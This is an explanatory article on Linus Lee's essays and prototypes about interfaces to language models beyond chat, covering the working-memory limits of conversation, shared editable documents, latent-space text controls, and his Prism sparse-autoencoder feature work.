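# Linus Lee's essays on interfaces to language models beyond chat

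## Linus Lee, the essays and the ideas they build on

Linus Lee is a software engineer and researcher in New York who works on ways to read, write and think with language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT. In two essays published in the spring of 2022, he argued that conversation with a model suits only a few kinds of task, and that people would get more from editing documents together with a model and from controls that change a text's meaning and style. He then built prototypes of those controls, and in 2024 he returned to the essays' proposals with better techniques.

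The central essay, *Imagining better interfaces to language models*, is dated 1 May 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year, so Lee was not criticising ChatGPT. His examples of conversation are LaMDA (a dialogue model from Google), Apple's Siri and customer-support bots. He has in mind models like GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. The essay also includes a social media post from 24 July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, so Lee edited the page at least once after publishing it.

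### Career

Lee has blogged since 2014. Before 2022 he worked as an engineer at Replit, Hack Club and Spensa, according to his home page. At the start of 2022 he took a year off to study tools that help people learn and read. In *Linus Lee Is Living With AI* (2022), an interview Every published three days after ChatGPT's release, he says he used to be an average product engineer and has no machine learning background. He spent the first half of the year on older language processing methods and turned to language models in May or June.

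The older methods mostly count words. Lee (2023) mentions two of them in *The Hidden Life of Embeddings*, TF-IDF and BM25, which rank documents by how often the search words appear in them and give rare words more weight. A note-taking app that Lee wrote for himself in early 2022 similarly treated two notes as related if they shared many short runs of words.

The two May essays date from about when Lee changed methods, and they are best read as a programme for later work. He more or less says so near the end of the second, *Thoughts at the boundary between machine and mind* (2022), where he complains that the properties he has just listed are vague and give little idea of what future interfaces will look like.

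That same year, Lee became the first Researcher in Residence at Betaworks, a New York startup investor (MLOps Community, *Generative Interfaces Beyond Chat*). He first demonstrated a prototype for controlling a model's text without rewriting the prompt publicly there in August 2022. In January 2023 he announced that he was joining Notion, which makes a note-taking and database app. He said he most enjoyed the early life of an idea but wanted to understand the later stages, when a company turns it into something that very many people use. *Seeing Like a Language Model* (Lee and Brinkmann, 2024) still lists him as a research engineer there in March 2024.

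Lee announced on 11 September 2024 that he was moving to Thrive Capital, an investment firm. As of mid-2026, he researches and advises on interfaces, AI deployment and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) there. His most recent listed talk, "Notational Intelligence" from June 2026, shares its title with an essay he wrote before he announced the move.

### The writings in order

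The dates below come from Lee's index of *Posts*, and most of the descriptions follow the summaries on his *Research* page. The index lists two posts in January 2023 and then none until 2024, a gap Lee attributed to the new job and a lot of travel. He published a burst of posts in the summer of 2024, including *Synthesizer for thought* (2024), which quotes the May 2022 essay and takes up a problem that essay left open.

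| Date | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 16 Nov 2021 | *AI as a creative collaborator* | AI as a precise, controllable tool or as a partner with a person's flexibility |
| 27 Nov 2021 | *Towards a research community for better thinking tools* | The people who work on knowledge tools, and how the scene might develop |
| 2 Jan 2022 | *Notational intelligence* | Better notation as a way to make people more capable |
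| 10 Mar 2022 | *A GPS for the mind* | Thinking tools as aids in the hunt for new explanations |
| 1 May 2022 | *Imagining better interfaces to language models* | The limits of conversation, and two alternatives |
| By 5 May 2022 | A short note on Lee's public stream | Interface design as an alignment problem |
| 5 May 2022 | *Thoughts at the boundary between machine and mind* | What a shared representation of ideas should be like |
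| 20 Jun 2022 | *Design with materials, not features* | Software as a few materials with consistent rules |
| 11 Jan 2023 | *Backpropagating through reasoning* | Changing a result and letting the change flow back to its source |
| 22 Jun 2024 | *Prism* | A report on finding recognisable concepts in a model's internal numbers |
| 23 Jun 2024 | *Synthesizer for thought* | Interfaces that such concepts would make possible |
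| 28 Jul 2024 | *A notebook for seeing with language models* | A demonstration of a tool for discovering relations between ideas |

Another report, *Contra*, describes a language model that a user can steer. Lee lists it without a date. His short note *Updates on 2024/2/3* (2024) wrongly dates *Notational intelligence* to 2023, while his index dates it to 2022.

### How a model continues a text

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one, usually a likely one. The software adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. The user's starting text is called the prompt. Because the software often picks with some randomness, the same prompt can lead to different results.

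This procedure doesn't require a conversation. To produce one, a programmer writes the opening of a script in which a user and a helpful assistant talk. The program adds the user's question as the next line, lets the model write the assistant's reply, stops it before it writes the user's next line, and displays only the reply. This is why Lee calls a chat product a thin wrapper.

*Thoughts at the boundary between machine and mind* discusses the prompt that turned DeepMind's model Gopher into a conversational partner. The prompt is 800 tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes) and introduces an assistant that "knows a lot, and always tells the truth". Most of it concerns conduct, such as being respectful and honest and avoiding bias and political statements. If people must use such a blunt instrument to tell a model how to behave, Lee argues, then interface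 design is part of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values and goals. The example does show engineers relying on a prompt to govern behaviour, but Lee doesn't test whether a more precise tool would have made Gopher more truthful.

Since 2022, chat products have come to rely on more than a script for the assistant's manner. Developers now also train their models on example dialogues and on people's ratings of answers, though the model still works by continuing a transcript.

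### Embeddings and latent space

Lee's alternative to the prompt depends on how language models represent text. A model computes with numbers, so it must first convert text into numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and the space that contains these points is called the latent space.

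Here is an invented example with two dimensions, where the first number stands for formality and the second for approval.

| Sentence | Formality | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| The committee regrets that it must decline your request. | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Nope, sorry. | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| The committee is delighted to approve your request. | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Yep, go for it! | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The formal refusal lies 1.7 units from the casual one and about 2.2 units from the casual approval, which differs from it in both respects. Subtracting the casual refusal from the formal refusal gives (1.7, 0), a direction that means only "more formal." Adding this direction to "Yep, go for it!" gives (0.9, 0.8), the exact position of the delighted committee's formal approval. Adding half of it gives (0.05, 0.8), which might correspond to something like "Yes, please go ahead." A formality slider would only set how much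 of that direction to add.

Real latent spaces are harder to work with. Lee says they have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while people struggle to navigate more than three or four, and *Synthesizer for thought* takes up this open problem. Individual coordinates rarely match a clear quality such as formality, so someone has to find the useful directions. An ordinary embedding model only turns text into numbers, so a writer also needs a second component that turns the moved point back into a sentence. In the demonstrations in his 2023 talk, Lee encodes a text, moves the point, decodes it and looks at what changed.

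Colour is a small space of this kind. Each colour on a screen is a point in three dimensions, but painters mix colours without thinking about coordinates. In *Updates on 2022/11/26* (2022), written four days before ChatGPT came out, Lee praised the colour-mixing wheel in the drawing app Paper because its users can pick from a palette or sample a colour from the canvas without ever seeing the space they are moving through. He imagined people swirling and remixing pieces of text in the same way.

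### Direct manipulation

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman set out the idea of direct manipulation in a 1983 article that tried to explain why users were so enthusiastic about certain programs, including full-screen text editors, early spreadsheets and video games. In these programs, the object of interest stays visible, and users act on it by moving or pressing things, without having to learn a command language. Each action is quick, small and easy to reverse, and users see its effect at once. The standard example is dragging a file to the trash, and dragging it out again to undo the deletion, which replaced typing a delete command with the file's name.

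By this measure, a prompt is closer to a typed command. The user can see the generated text but cannot manipulate any part of it directly. To change its tone, the user rewords the instruction and gets a new text, which may differ in other ways too.

Lee does not think dragging is always better. *Backpropagating through reasoning* acknowledges that programs and queries can express things that dragging can't, such as repetition, and describes language models as similarly powerful and versatile, but indirect. The post looks for a way to combine the two approaches, modeled on Glisp, a drawing app in which a short program produces the picture. When the user resizes a circle with the mouse, the app rewrites the number in the program that set the radius. Lee wanted the equivalent for prose, where a writer could add a bullet point to a summary and see the full document change to match.

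### Tools for thought

Lee wrote for an audience that had been discussing such things for years. "Tools for thought" is a loose name for software meant to help people think, and for the designers, programmers and writers who care about it. They have never been quite satisfied with the name. Critchlow (2022) loved Lee's call for a research community but disliked the phrase, and admitted to having nothing better. Matuschak's *Lessons from 2021* also has a section on cultivating a better scene. Brown University offered a course on the subject in 2026.

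Of the people in this field, Lee draws most on the designer Bret Victor. Victor holds that a medium for thinking should put thoughts into a form that people can see and move with their hands, and that paper does this badly for anything that changes. *Notational intelligence* quotes him at length. In a newsletter, *Maps and compasses* (2024), Lee also discusses Victor's complaint that journalists oversimplified the prototypes and writing of Doug Engelbart, who demonstrated the mouse and on-screen collaborative editing in 1968. Lee adds that a maker often builds a particular thing as a step towards articulating or testing a larger view. Lee's demos make more sense as steps of this kind than as unfinished products.

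In *Notational intelligence*, Lee argues that the form in which people write an idea down affects what they can do with it. Multiplication, for example, is routine with Arabic numerals but was a job for specialists with Roman ones. The modest version of this claim is well supported. Brown University's *14 Notation I*, a set of course slides, uses a 1995 analysis of number systems by Zhang and Norman to show that different notations support different numerical tasks. Lee goes much further in the later *Updates on 2024/2/3*, where he predicts that language models will turn out to owe their success to how they represent knowledge internally, rather than to anything very remarkable in the algorithm. This is a guess, and it is hard to test because the training algorithm produces the representation.

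Lee's second May essay builds on the idea of a "boundary object", which he met in a piece by Matt Webb about computer files. Sociologists use the term for a thing that several groups can each work with in their own way while it remains the same thing underneath. For example, a user can move a file without knowing how the disk stores it, and the operating system can store the file regardless of what the user wants it for. Lee asks what could play the same role for ideas passing between a person and a model. He wants an object that people can pick up and combine with others, that shows at a glance how it relates to them, and that keeps a record of where it came from. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since ideas have no properties as clearly defined as a file's type and size.

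The closest technical precursor is *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, which Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen published in the online journal Distill in 2017. They used a model that had learned a latent space of typefaces. To make a bolding tool, they subtracted the average position of the other fonts from the average position of the bold ones, then moved any font they wanted to embolden in the resulting direction. The committee example above uses the same arithmetic. Carter and Nielsen also distinguished between using AI to get an answer to a problem and using it to gain new operations to think with. Lee credits the article with showing that a model can learn to measure a fuzzy quality, such as how italic a typeface is, and nearly everything he later tried with sentences builds on it.

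Typefaces are an easy case, though, because a letter halfway between regular and bold is still a letter, and users can check it at a glance. The point halfway between two sentences may not decode to a sentence anyone would write, and users have to read the result to find out.

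## Why Lee thought conversation was a poor interface

Lee makes two arguments against conversation in his central essay, though he doesn't separate them, and neither depends on embeddings. The first is that, historically, the earliest interface to a new computer capability is rarely the best one, and chat is an early interface. The second is that most useful tasks require people to keep track of information, and a conversation doesn't help them do it. The arguments are independent, and the second has held up better.

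### Files, web addresses and chat

Lee argues that when computers gain a new ability, the first programs to use it expose the underlying mechanism more or less as it is. Later designers find ideas that suit people better, and most users stop seeing the mechanism. His main example is the file. Operating systems keep data as files in a hierarchy of folders, and Windows 98 showed users that hierarchy directly. Programmers and creative professionals still work this way. But people don't dig through folders to find a holiday picture in the iPhone's Photos app or a playlist on Spotify. Even in programs that show files, people can often pick from five or ten recent ones or search by typing a few words.

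His other example is the web address. On the early web, people wrote short, memorable addresses by hand, and browsers displayed them prominently. Later, people often found pages through search engines and social media instead, and software began to generate addresses that pointed to a database record. People had less reason to read addresses, and most browsers now hide part of them.

Lee thought language models had only reached their Windows 98 stage. They work by continuing a text, which a completion box exposes directly, while a chat window wraps it in a dialogue script. He thought this was unlikely to be the most effective way to use a model, and expected new interface ideas to come and go over the following decade. He allowed that plain completion might be the most useful feature in a writing tool, where a stuck author wants help finishing a paragraph.

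Files and web addresses are only two examples, too few to establish a law, and they fit the pattern less neatly than they seem to. A file is already an office metaphor for what a disk stores as numbered blocks, and a web address stands in for a numerical one. In both cases, users moved on from something designers had already made friendlier. This fits the general idea that interfaces keep changing, but it gives no particular reason to expect chat to be replaced next. Chat is also further from the raw mechanism than a completion box is, since somebody had to invent the assistant and the turn-taking. And people know how to hold a conversation before they ever use a computer.

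An interface can be widely used and still be poor, so the enormous number of people who use chat products doesn't prove Lee wrong. Nearly everyone with a Windows PC in 1998 used folders, for example, even though folders were a poor way to find a photograph. Companies have also offered their best models through chat windows, so the number of users reflects the appeal of the models as well as that of the window. Ordinary people clearly don't find chat too awkward to use, but Lee never claimed they did.

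### What a conversation leaves to memory

The second argument is about working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind while doing something else. Lee's example is booking a trip on the travel site Expedia. While he searches for a return flight, the page still displays the date, time and airline of his outbound flight, so he doesn't need to remember them.

Suppose a traveller books the same trip by exchanging messages with a bot. She settles on an outbound flight that lands on Friday at 21:55. She asks about flights home, and the bot lists five, with times and prices. To work out which of them leaves her two full days in the city, she needs her arrival time, which is now several messages up. She can remember it, scroll back for it or ask the bot to repeat it. If she asks, the answer pushes the five return flights further up the screen. Every hotel and train she adds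 makes this worse, and eventually the bot is delivering a screenful of information one message at a time.

Lee gives a list of tasks that have this problem and a shorter list of tasks that don't. The table covers most of both.

| Task | What the user has to keep track of | Does Lee accept conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | Places considered, bookings made | No |
| Managing a project | Work done and work outstanding | No |
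| Researching a topic | Sources found so far, often as open browser tabs | No |
| Making a decision | The options and how they compare | No |
| Following instructions | Steps done, steps missed, steps left | No |
| Asking for the time or the weather | Nothing | Yes |
| Sending a message, playing music | Nothing | Yes |
| Brainstorming | The ideas worth keeping | Yes, with notes kept somewhere else |

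The lists make it plausible that many useful tasks involve keeping track of things. Lee says "most" do, but supporting that would require a count of what people do with computers, which he doesn't offer.

He also overstates the problem when he writes that information in a conversation can't stick around. That is true of a phone line or a voice assistant such as Siri, his standard example. A written chat keeps everything, but in the order people said it, with abandoned plans next to current ones. *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future* gives a good example, in which a chatbot rewrites a passage about Walden Pond in more active language. Both versions are on the page, but the reader has to scroll between them line by line to find out what changed.

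The Gradient's *What's Missing From LLM Chatbots* uses travel planning as an example of a task that needs several exchanges, because a traveller would find it far too much effort to list every preference at once, including those of her companions. This is right about how the bot should learn what she wants, but Lee's complaint is about where her decisions are kept once she has made them. A program could ask its questions in a chat and keep the itinerary on a page beside it, so the traveller would have very little to remember. The memory argument is therefore much weaker against a chat beside a persistent document than against conversation on its own.

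Lee's essay relies on examples, so it doesn't measure how much the missing page hinders people. A good experiment would give everyone the same model and task, have half of them work from a transcript alone, and compare errors, time and mental effort. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI at work, has reviewed research on the mental load of chat. According to Big Medium, he concludes that chat interfaces demand heavy effort and that this undermines complex, specialised work. He suspects that some of the disappointment with AI comes from the interfaces and not from the models. Mollick and Lee therefore agree that chat makes work harder, but Big Medium gives no measurements, so its report doesn't establish how large the effect is or whether a document beside the chat would remove it.

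Mollick's remedy is for the AI to generate a suitable interface on the spot, such as a chart inside a conversation or a small custom app. In 2022, Lee had similarly wondered whether software might be synthesising new interfaces for every task within a decade.

### An object that both can change

Lee's first alternative to conversation is a document you can talk to. The person and the model write it together, and it records whatever they need to keep track of. He compares it to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code inside a programmer's editor, and wants the same for everything besides code. His general rule is that the interface should turn any context the person and the model share into something visible.

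For the traveller, this could be an itinerary. She types "home on Sunday, not too late" under her outbound flight, and the model adds three flights below that line. She deletes two, and the model can read her decision from the page without another message. If she comes back a week later, the itinerary contains the current plan without the discussion that led to it.

In May 2022 Lee showed a working example of a shared environment: a version of the UNIX shell, the program in which people type commands to the operating system, that accepted ordinary language. To copy a file, a user could describe the copy in English instead of typing "cp my-file.txt new-file.txt", and the model would carry it out. He considered attaching the shell to a keyboard shortcut that would work anywhere on the computer. He liked that he and the model acted on the same files, so he didn't have to reach everything through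 what he called "the narrow pipe of a text conversation".

Typing a request to this shell is still a lot like sending a chat message, except that the copied file stays in its folder, where the user can open it, rename it or hand it to another program without asking the model. But users also need to see what changes in a shared environment, and a shell doesn't normally display the folder after each command. It also has no general way to undo one. Someone who asks it to clear out old drafts may not find out which files were treated as old until one is missing. An itinerary on a page is much safer in this respect, because the traveller can see the lines that change.

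Coding agents, which use a language model to write, run and repair programs, now work much as Lee's shell did. A programmer often starts one from a command line and points it at a folder of files that both then edit. This supports Lee's case for a shared object but weakens his historical argument, in which files and command lines were supposed to fade from view. Lee did exempt programmers when he said that people no longer think about files. But files and command lines came back into heavier use because language models handle text files and typed commands so well, and a theory in which raw mechanisms steadily disappear gives no reason to expect that.

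### Tools and collaborators

Sharing a document with a model doesn't settle how much the model may do to it unasked. Lee had addressed this question six months earlier in *AI as a creative collaborator*, which places AI features on a spectrum from tool to collaborator. The user calls on a tool for a specific job, such as highlighting awkward wording or erasing an object from a photo, and decides how much freedom it has. A collaborator works on the same material as the user, with the same controls. It might find a repeated pattern in a programmer's code and move it into a reusable function, or paste in pictures by an artist whose use of colour resembles the user's.

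Lee sees two advantages in the collaborator. Designers don't need to add a button for each thing the AI can do, because it can do anything a human colleague with access to the program could. And users have nothing new to learn. His imperfect example is the grey text that Gmail and Google Docs suggest ahead of the cursor, which the writer accepts by pressing Tab.

Lee lists some unsettled details, including whether a person should have to approve every suggestion, and calls them minutiae, but approval matters much more than that in a shared document. The traveller can stop memorising her flights only if she trusts the page. If the model can edit the page while she is away, she has to remember what it said before to notice a change, which is some of the work the document was supposed to save her. A visible list of edits would solve this.

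### Interface design as alignment

In a short note from early May 2022, Lee also argues that as AI systems become more capable and harder to understand, more will depend on the interfaces through which people work with them. He thinks a person without the right interface to a superhuman intelligence will be as powerless as a mathematician without modern notation. Because interfaces and notations supply the vocabulary that people and machines use to stay aligned with each other, he considers interface design an alignment problem. He says chat and prompt engineering are not the answer, and asks whether a person could zoom in on a question by pinching it, or shrug at a computer.

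Alignment usually refers to an AI system's goals. In Lee's note, it means something closer to mutual understanding, where the person can express an intention precisely and see how the machine interpreted it. The two senses overlap. Some failures happen because an instruction was vague, and an interface that showed the system's interpretation before it acted would catch a number of these. A good display might also let people notice sooner that a system was doing something odd.

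But a system can understand an instruction and still do something else, and then a clearer instruction doesn't help. Lee's comparison to notation obscures this possibility, because notation has no goals. The same gap appears in a later note on Linus's stream, where he calls the fidelity of interfaces the bottleneck to human progress and remarks that a fast jet only reaches the wrong destination sooner if its pilot can't steer precisely. This analogy assumes that the controls are connected to the jet. Whether a model's internal goals respond to its controls is a large part of what alignment researchers worry about, and Lee doesn't address it in either note. In the May note, he makes a fair case that interfaces matter to alignment, but he doesn't describe any failure that a better interface would have prevented or argue that improving interfaces would be enough.

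### Handing over the whole task

The memory argument assumes that the user does the task, with some help. If an agent can do the whole task, the user has less to keep track of. A traveller who says "get me to Lisbon for the weekend" and receives a complete set of tickets doesn't have to compare a return flight with an outbound one.

In *Complete delegation* (2024), Lee describes a chatbot he built to be as opaque as possible. He sent it questions and requests through iMessage, and it acted on his data without asking for approval. The chat showed him only its messages, not the operations it performed or what it recorded. The only safeguard was that it could add data but never delete any. At first he checked the database after every exchange. Within a few hours he had stopped, and he no longer cared what format the records took as long as he got good answers later.

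Lee says he trusted the bot because it succeeded so often. But once he stopped checking, he could notice only the failures that showed up in an answer, so he would have counted a wrong record he never asked about as a success. He had also built the system himself and used it for only a few hours, which makes his experience weak evidence. The safeguard doesn't carry over to many everyday tasks, either. An extra database entry does little harm, but a non-refundable ticket for the wrong Friday costs money. A traveller who delegates the booking should still want to see one clear page before she pays, though that is much less than Lee originally asked for.

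In the same note, Lee writes that he used to regard chat as the primitive version of richer interfaces to come, but now expects the two to coexist and improve side by side. This retracts the historical argument as it applies to chat but does not affect the memory argument.

Lee had been warming to conversation for some time. His March 2023 note *Optimizing for generative chat* says that nearly all of his best ideas come from talking with people, often when nobody is trying to solve anything. He found ChatGPT and Claude useful but unimaginative, which he blamed on training that rewards helpfulness. His own chatbot ran on Cosmo-XL, a model that learned from natural human dialogue, and he thought it came closer to talking with a friend. So by 2023, his complaint about brainstorming with a chatbot was mostly about the chatbot rather than conversation itself. His older advice to keep notes outside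 the chat still makes sense. For example, julian.digital's *The case against conversational interfaces* (2025), which treats conversation as an addition to existing interfaces, began as an hour-long conversation with ChatGPT during a walk and ended up as a written outline before it became an essay.

In June 2024, Lee listed what would make conversation with a model more natural. Chat products at the time started every session in a new thread and gave one reply to each message. He wanted both sides to be able to interrupt, so that nobody had to pack everything into a single long message, and he wanted the model to know whether minutes or months had passed since the last exchange. He also wanted one continuous conversation, like a text thread with a friend, in which either side could refer to something from long ago. This last wish is in tension with the 2022 essay, because a flight time is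 even harder to find in a thread that runs for years than in one that runs for an afternoon. The user would depend entirely on the model to find things.

### The magic button

In two essays from August 2024, Lee offers a better way to sort tasks than by whether they involve keeping track of information. He distinguishes between instrumental and engaged uses of an interface. An instrumental user wants a result and doesn't care how it comes about. An engaged user gets something from the process itself, either because it is enjoyable or because there is no other way to get what they want. Lee's test for instrumental use is whether the user would press a magic button that completed the task instantly and exactly as required.

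People who order food or follow turn-by-turn directions would press the button, but people playing guitar or learning from flash cards wouldn't. Many things serve both kinds of use. A map is instrumental for a driver with an address and engaged for a newcomer getting to know the city. Lee admits he once felt something like a moral aversion to instrumental tools. He now thinks both kinds are worth building, though he still prefers to work on the engaged kind.

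The test weakens Lee's 2022 argument for his own leading example, booking a flight. Most people would press the button without a second thought, so a capable agent ought to be the better option, whether or not it works through chat. The argument is stronger for other items on his list, such as making a decision or understanding a financial forecast. Someone choosing between two jobs may not know what she wants until she has compared them. An agent could give her the answer, but she would have no way to recognise it as the right one. Keeping the options in view is a large part of such tasks, so handing over the whole task defeats the purpose.

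*What makes a good human interface?* (2024) says that engaged users need to see information clearly from useful perspectives and to express what they want as naturally and precisely as they like. Lee points to programs that turn hidden steps into things people can work with. A spreadsheet puts the intermediate results of a calculation into cells. Version control stores the successive states of a document and lets people undo or reorder individual changes.

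Lee's idea of a document you can talk to falls short of this standard. It would keep the job-seeker's notes in front of her, but she would still have to read them, work out what they implied, and type in her conclusions. Lee complains that even the best thinking tools let people play only with words, not with the thoughts behind them.

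## Direct and continuous control of text

Lee's second alternative to conversation was to let people change a text's meaning and style directly, without putting the change into words. He admitted it was more abstract and less developed than the shared document. A user could point a model at a destination concept and have it write towards that concept, drag a handle on an essay to make it less formal or more academic, or drag one sentence onto another to see which sentences lie between them. In each case the text would change as she moved her hand, whereas with a prompt she has to wait, read the result and try again. Lee thought the quicker feedback would make the work feel more like play.

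### Between two sentences

Dragging one sentence onto another moves it along the straight line between their embeddings. If the embeddings are a and b, the point a fraction t of the way from a to b is (1 − t)a + tb. In the committee example, the formal refusal is at (0.9, −0.6) and the casual approval is at (−0.8, 0.8), so the halfway point is (0.05, 0.1). That is roughly neutral in both respects and might correspond to "We'll have to see." Few people who start with a refusal and an approval will want this. Interpolation blends every difference between the two sentences at once, so a writer who only wants the refusal to sound more casual needs a handle for formality.

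To turn a point such as (0.05, 0.1) back into words, Lee trained Contra, a text autoencoder that converts text to embeddings and back. He started from T5, an older Google model with an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes it, and trained it to restore passages from damaged copies. T5's decoder can use separate numbers for every word of the input, but Contra's encoder pools everything into a single embedding. That embedding must carry the passage's topic, names and punctuation, because the decoder has no other source for them.

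### The prototypes

Lee demonstrated Contra at the 2023 AI Engineer Summit on a short description of Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Diaspora*. The encoder turned the description into 2,048 numbers, and the decoder reconstructed it with the title and most of the content intact but some wording changed. When Lee decoded random points nearby, the title disappeared and the name Greg referred to someone else, so a short move in the latent space can produce what a reader would consider a serious mistake.

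His handles worked better. He made them from example texts, using the same averaging that Carter and Nielsen had used on typefaces. Moving the *Diaspora* description along the direction for shorter text gave shorter descriptions of the same topic, and moving it farther made them shorter still. On a canvas, he laid out several versions, cloned one he liked and made the clone more negative. He could also use the directions to measure text. A pessimistic rewrite by ChatGPT lay farther along the negative direction than the original, while the two were about equal in length.

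In the talk, Lee combined two passages by joining roughly the first thousand coordinates of the *Diaspora* embedding to the last thousand from a story about an old Mediterranean town. This is cruder than dragging from one passage to the other. The decoder still produced readable text with traces of both, but the user can't choose which traits come from which passage. Lee did show a true interpolation with images, in which six pictures led fairly smoothly from his photograph to his cartoon avatar. He then tried to add a beach, but none appeared.

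In the same talk, Lee compared prompting to "steering a car from the backseat with a pool noodle." His own controls were also somewhat imprecise. Each one moved the embedding of a finished passage and generated a whole new passage from it, so even a small edit could change any word, whereas dragging a file to the trash doesn't affect the other files.

### From unknown numbers to named features

In 2022, Lee had met two obstacles. People can't navigate hundreds of dimensions, and he didn't know what the numbers in an embedding meant. He could cluster embeddings and interpolate between them, but he couldn't explain why one contained 0.8 where another had 0.3. Averaging examples avoids this problem only for qualities someone has already thought of.

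The second obstacle changed his view of interpretability. In 2022 he doubted that even a fully understood model would give users the feeling of guiding a text by hand. By 2024 he considered understanding models fundamental to any richer interface, and he was building his controls on research he had earlier expected little from. The two positions are compatible, since understanding a model could be necessary for good controls but not sufficient.

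The result was Prism, which Lee worked on at Notion, mostly between December 2023 and February 2024. It searches a latent space for features, which are directions that stand for something people can recognise. It is based on the theory of superposition, which holds that a model stores far more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The overlap does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together, as with cooking and memory allocation in C++.

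Lee split a collection of English text into about 31 million sentences and computed a Contra embedding for each. He then trained a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. He tried dictionaries 8, 16, 32 and 64 times the size of the embedding, but only the smallest, which had about 8,000 features for embeddings of 1,024 numbers, gave good results.

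The sparse autoencoder first gives every feature an activation, a number that is zero when the feature is absent and grows as the feature gets stronger. It then multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results, plus a constant, to rebuild the embedding. Training minimises the average of this quantity over all the sentences:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here x is the original embedding, x̂ is the rebuilt one and f is the list of activations. The first term is the squared distance between the two embeddings, so it penalises inaccuracy. The second is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant, λ, so it penalises the use of many features. If λ is 0.05, a rebuilt embedding that is 0.3 away from the original, with activations totalling 2, has a loss of 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19. A perfect one with activations totalling 5 has a loss of 0.25, so training favours the simpler,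 slightly inaccurate version. If λ is too large early on, many features stop activating. Lee prevented this by raising λ gradually over the first quarter of training.

Training doesn't name the directions it produces, so Lee used GPT-4 to label them. For each direction, he showed GPT-4 up to 50 of the sentences that activated it most strongly, along with some that didn't, and asked for a label of four to eight words. GPT-4 then estimated what share of each group fitted the label, and Lee used the difference as a confidence score. A label as general as "Coherent, factual English sentences" might fit 98% of both groups and so score zero. The directions Lee found represent features such as baking, French, sentences that start with the letter L and the "not…, but…" construction. Larger embedding models had more specific features. The smallest had a general feature for Christian themes, while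 the largest had separate features for Bible verses with and without their numbers.

Researchers now dispute the superposition premise. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that the field misread the classic evidence for it. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), finds that a model's individual neurons can be described concisely without a learned dictionary. This finding weakens the general case for starting with a sparse autoencoder, but it doesn't transfer directly to Prism, because the numbers in a Contra embedding are a pooled summary and not neurons of the kind studied.

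### Three ways to apply a feature

When two features overlap, editing text with one also changes the other. For example, in an invented two-dimensional space, nautical language might have the direction (1, 0) and travel the direction (0.6, 0.8). To measure how strongly an embedding expresses a feature, we multiply their matching coordinates and add the products. Adding (2, 0) to an embedding raises its nautical reading by 2, but also raises its travel reading by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Adding (2, −1.5) instead raises the nautical reading by 2 and leaves the travel reading unchanged, since 2 × 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.8 = 0, but it moves the embedding 2.5 units rather than 2.

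Lee tried three methods. Addition adds the feature's direction to the embedding, as with (2, 0) above. Sparse autoencoder intervention converts the embedding into activations, sets the chosen one to a new value, converts the result back and restores whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Feature gradients starts with addition, then adjusts the embedding in hundreds of small steps until its readings are as close as possible to the ones the user wants. In the invented space, it would reach (2, −1.5). A real dictionary has eight times as many features as the embedding has dimensions, so the method can usually only approximate those readings.

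He compared the methods by using each one to apply a feature for nautical terms to a description of his own research. The description says that he prototypes software to help people become "clearer thinkers and more prolific dreamers."

| Method | End of the edited passage | The researcher's work |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Sailors and engineers "navigate faster and more dreamily" | Research that helps them make vessels |
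| Sparse autoencoder intervention | Crews become "more proficient and more brilliant navigators" | Designing software and creative ideas |
| Feature gradients | A crew become "better thinkers and more prolific swimmers" | Training the crew |

Lee prefers the third version here because it keeps much of the original wording and sentence structure. But only the second still mentions software, and all three replace Lee's "I" with a woman in the third person, a change unrelated to ships. After hundreds of edits, he thought addition suited broad changes of topic or voice and feature gradients suited precise ones, such as adding a particular word, though he had not studied this systematically.

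The intervention should also differ less from addition than Lee suggests. It converts the edited activations back to an embedding by adding up feature directions, then restores everything the sparse autoencoder missed. If the nautical activation rises by 2, the embedding moves by exactly twice the nautical direction, as it would under addition. When both methods use the same direction, they can differ only in how far they move the embedding. Lee expected cleaner edits from the intervention because the autoencoder has learned to separate overlapping features, but its better result on the nautical passage probably reflects a smaller edit or chance in the decoding.

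### Controls for readers and writers

*Synthesizer for thought* compares these techniques to the mathematics of sound, which let engineers take a sound apart, change the components and play the result. Lee sketches several controls that would do the same for text. A heatmap colours each sentence by how strongly it expresses a feature, such as water in the opening of *Moby-Dick*. It could help a reader find escalating rhetoric across thousands of books. Sliders set how narrative or technical a passage is, and a track view, like the one in music software, varies those settings from sentence to sentence. In a semantic diff, hovering over a control such as "Figurative language" shows alternative sentences for the user to compare before choosing one.

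A month later, *A notebook for seeing with language models* (2024) applied the idea to a personal library. A user writes down a thought, sees which concepts it shares with her saved documents, groups several of these concepts into a new one and charts how its prominence changes over time.

These designs handle high dimensionality by showing a few features at once, but someone still has to find those few among thousands. Lee concedes that features have made the problem worse in this respect, and suggests that people may need a new notation for them, perhaps icons. The writing tools are also much more demanding than the reading tools, because a heatmap only requires the software to detect a feature, while a slider requires it to change that feature in the text without changing anything else.

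### Steering against prompting

Lee acknowledged several limits of Prism. He picked the published examples by hand. He trained on 31 million sentences, using each twice, while other published work on sparse autoencoders used tens of billions of samples. GPT-4 labelled features only from the sentences that activated them most strongly, so a label could miss a second meaning that shows up at weaker activations. He also said editing embeddings couldn't yet compete with prompting a larger model.

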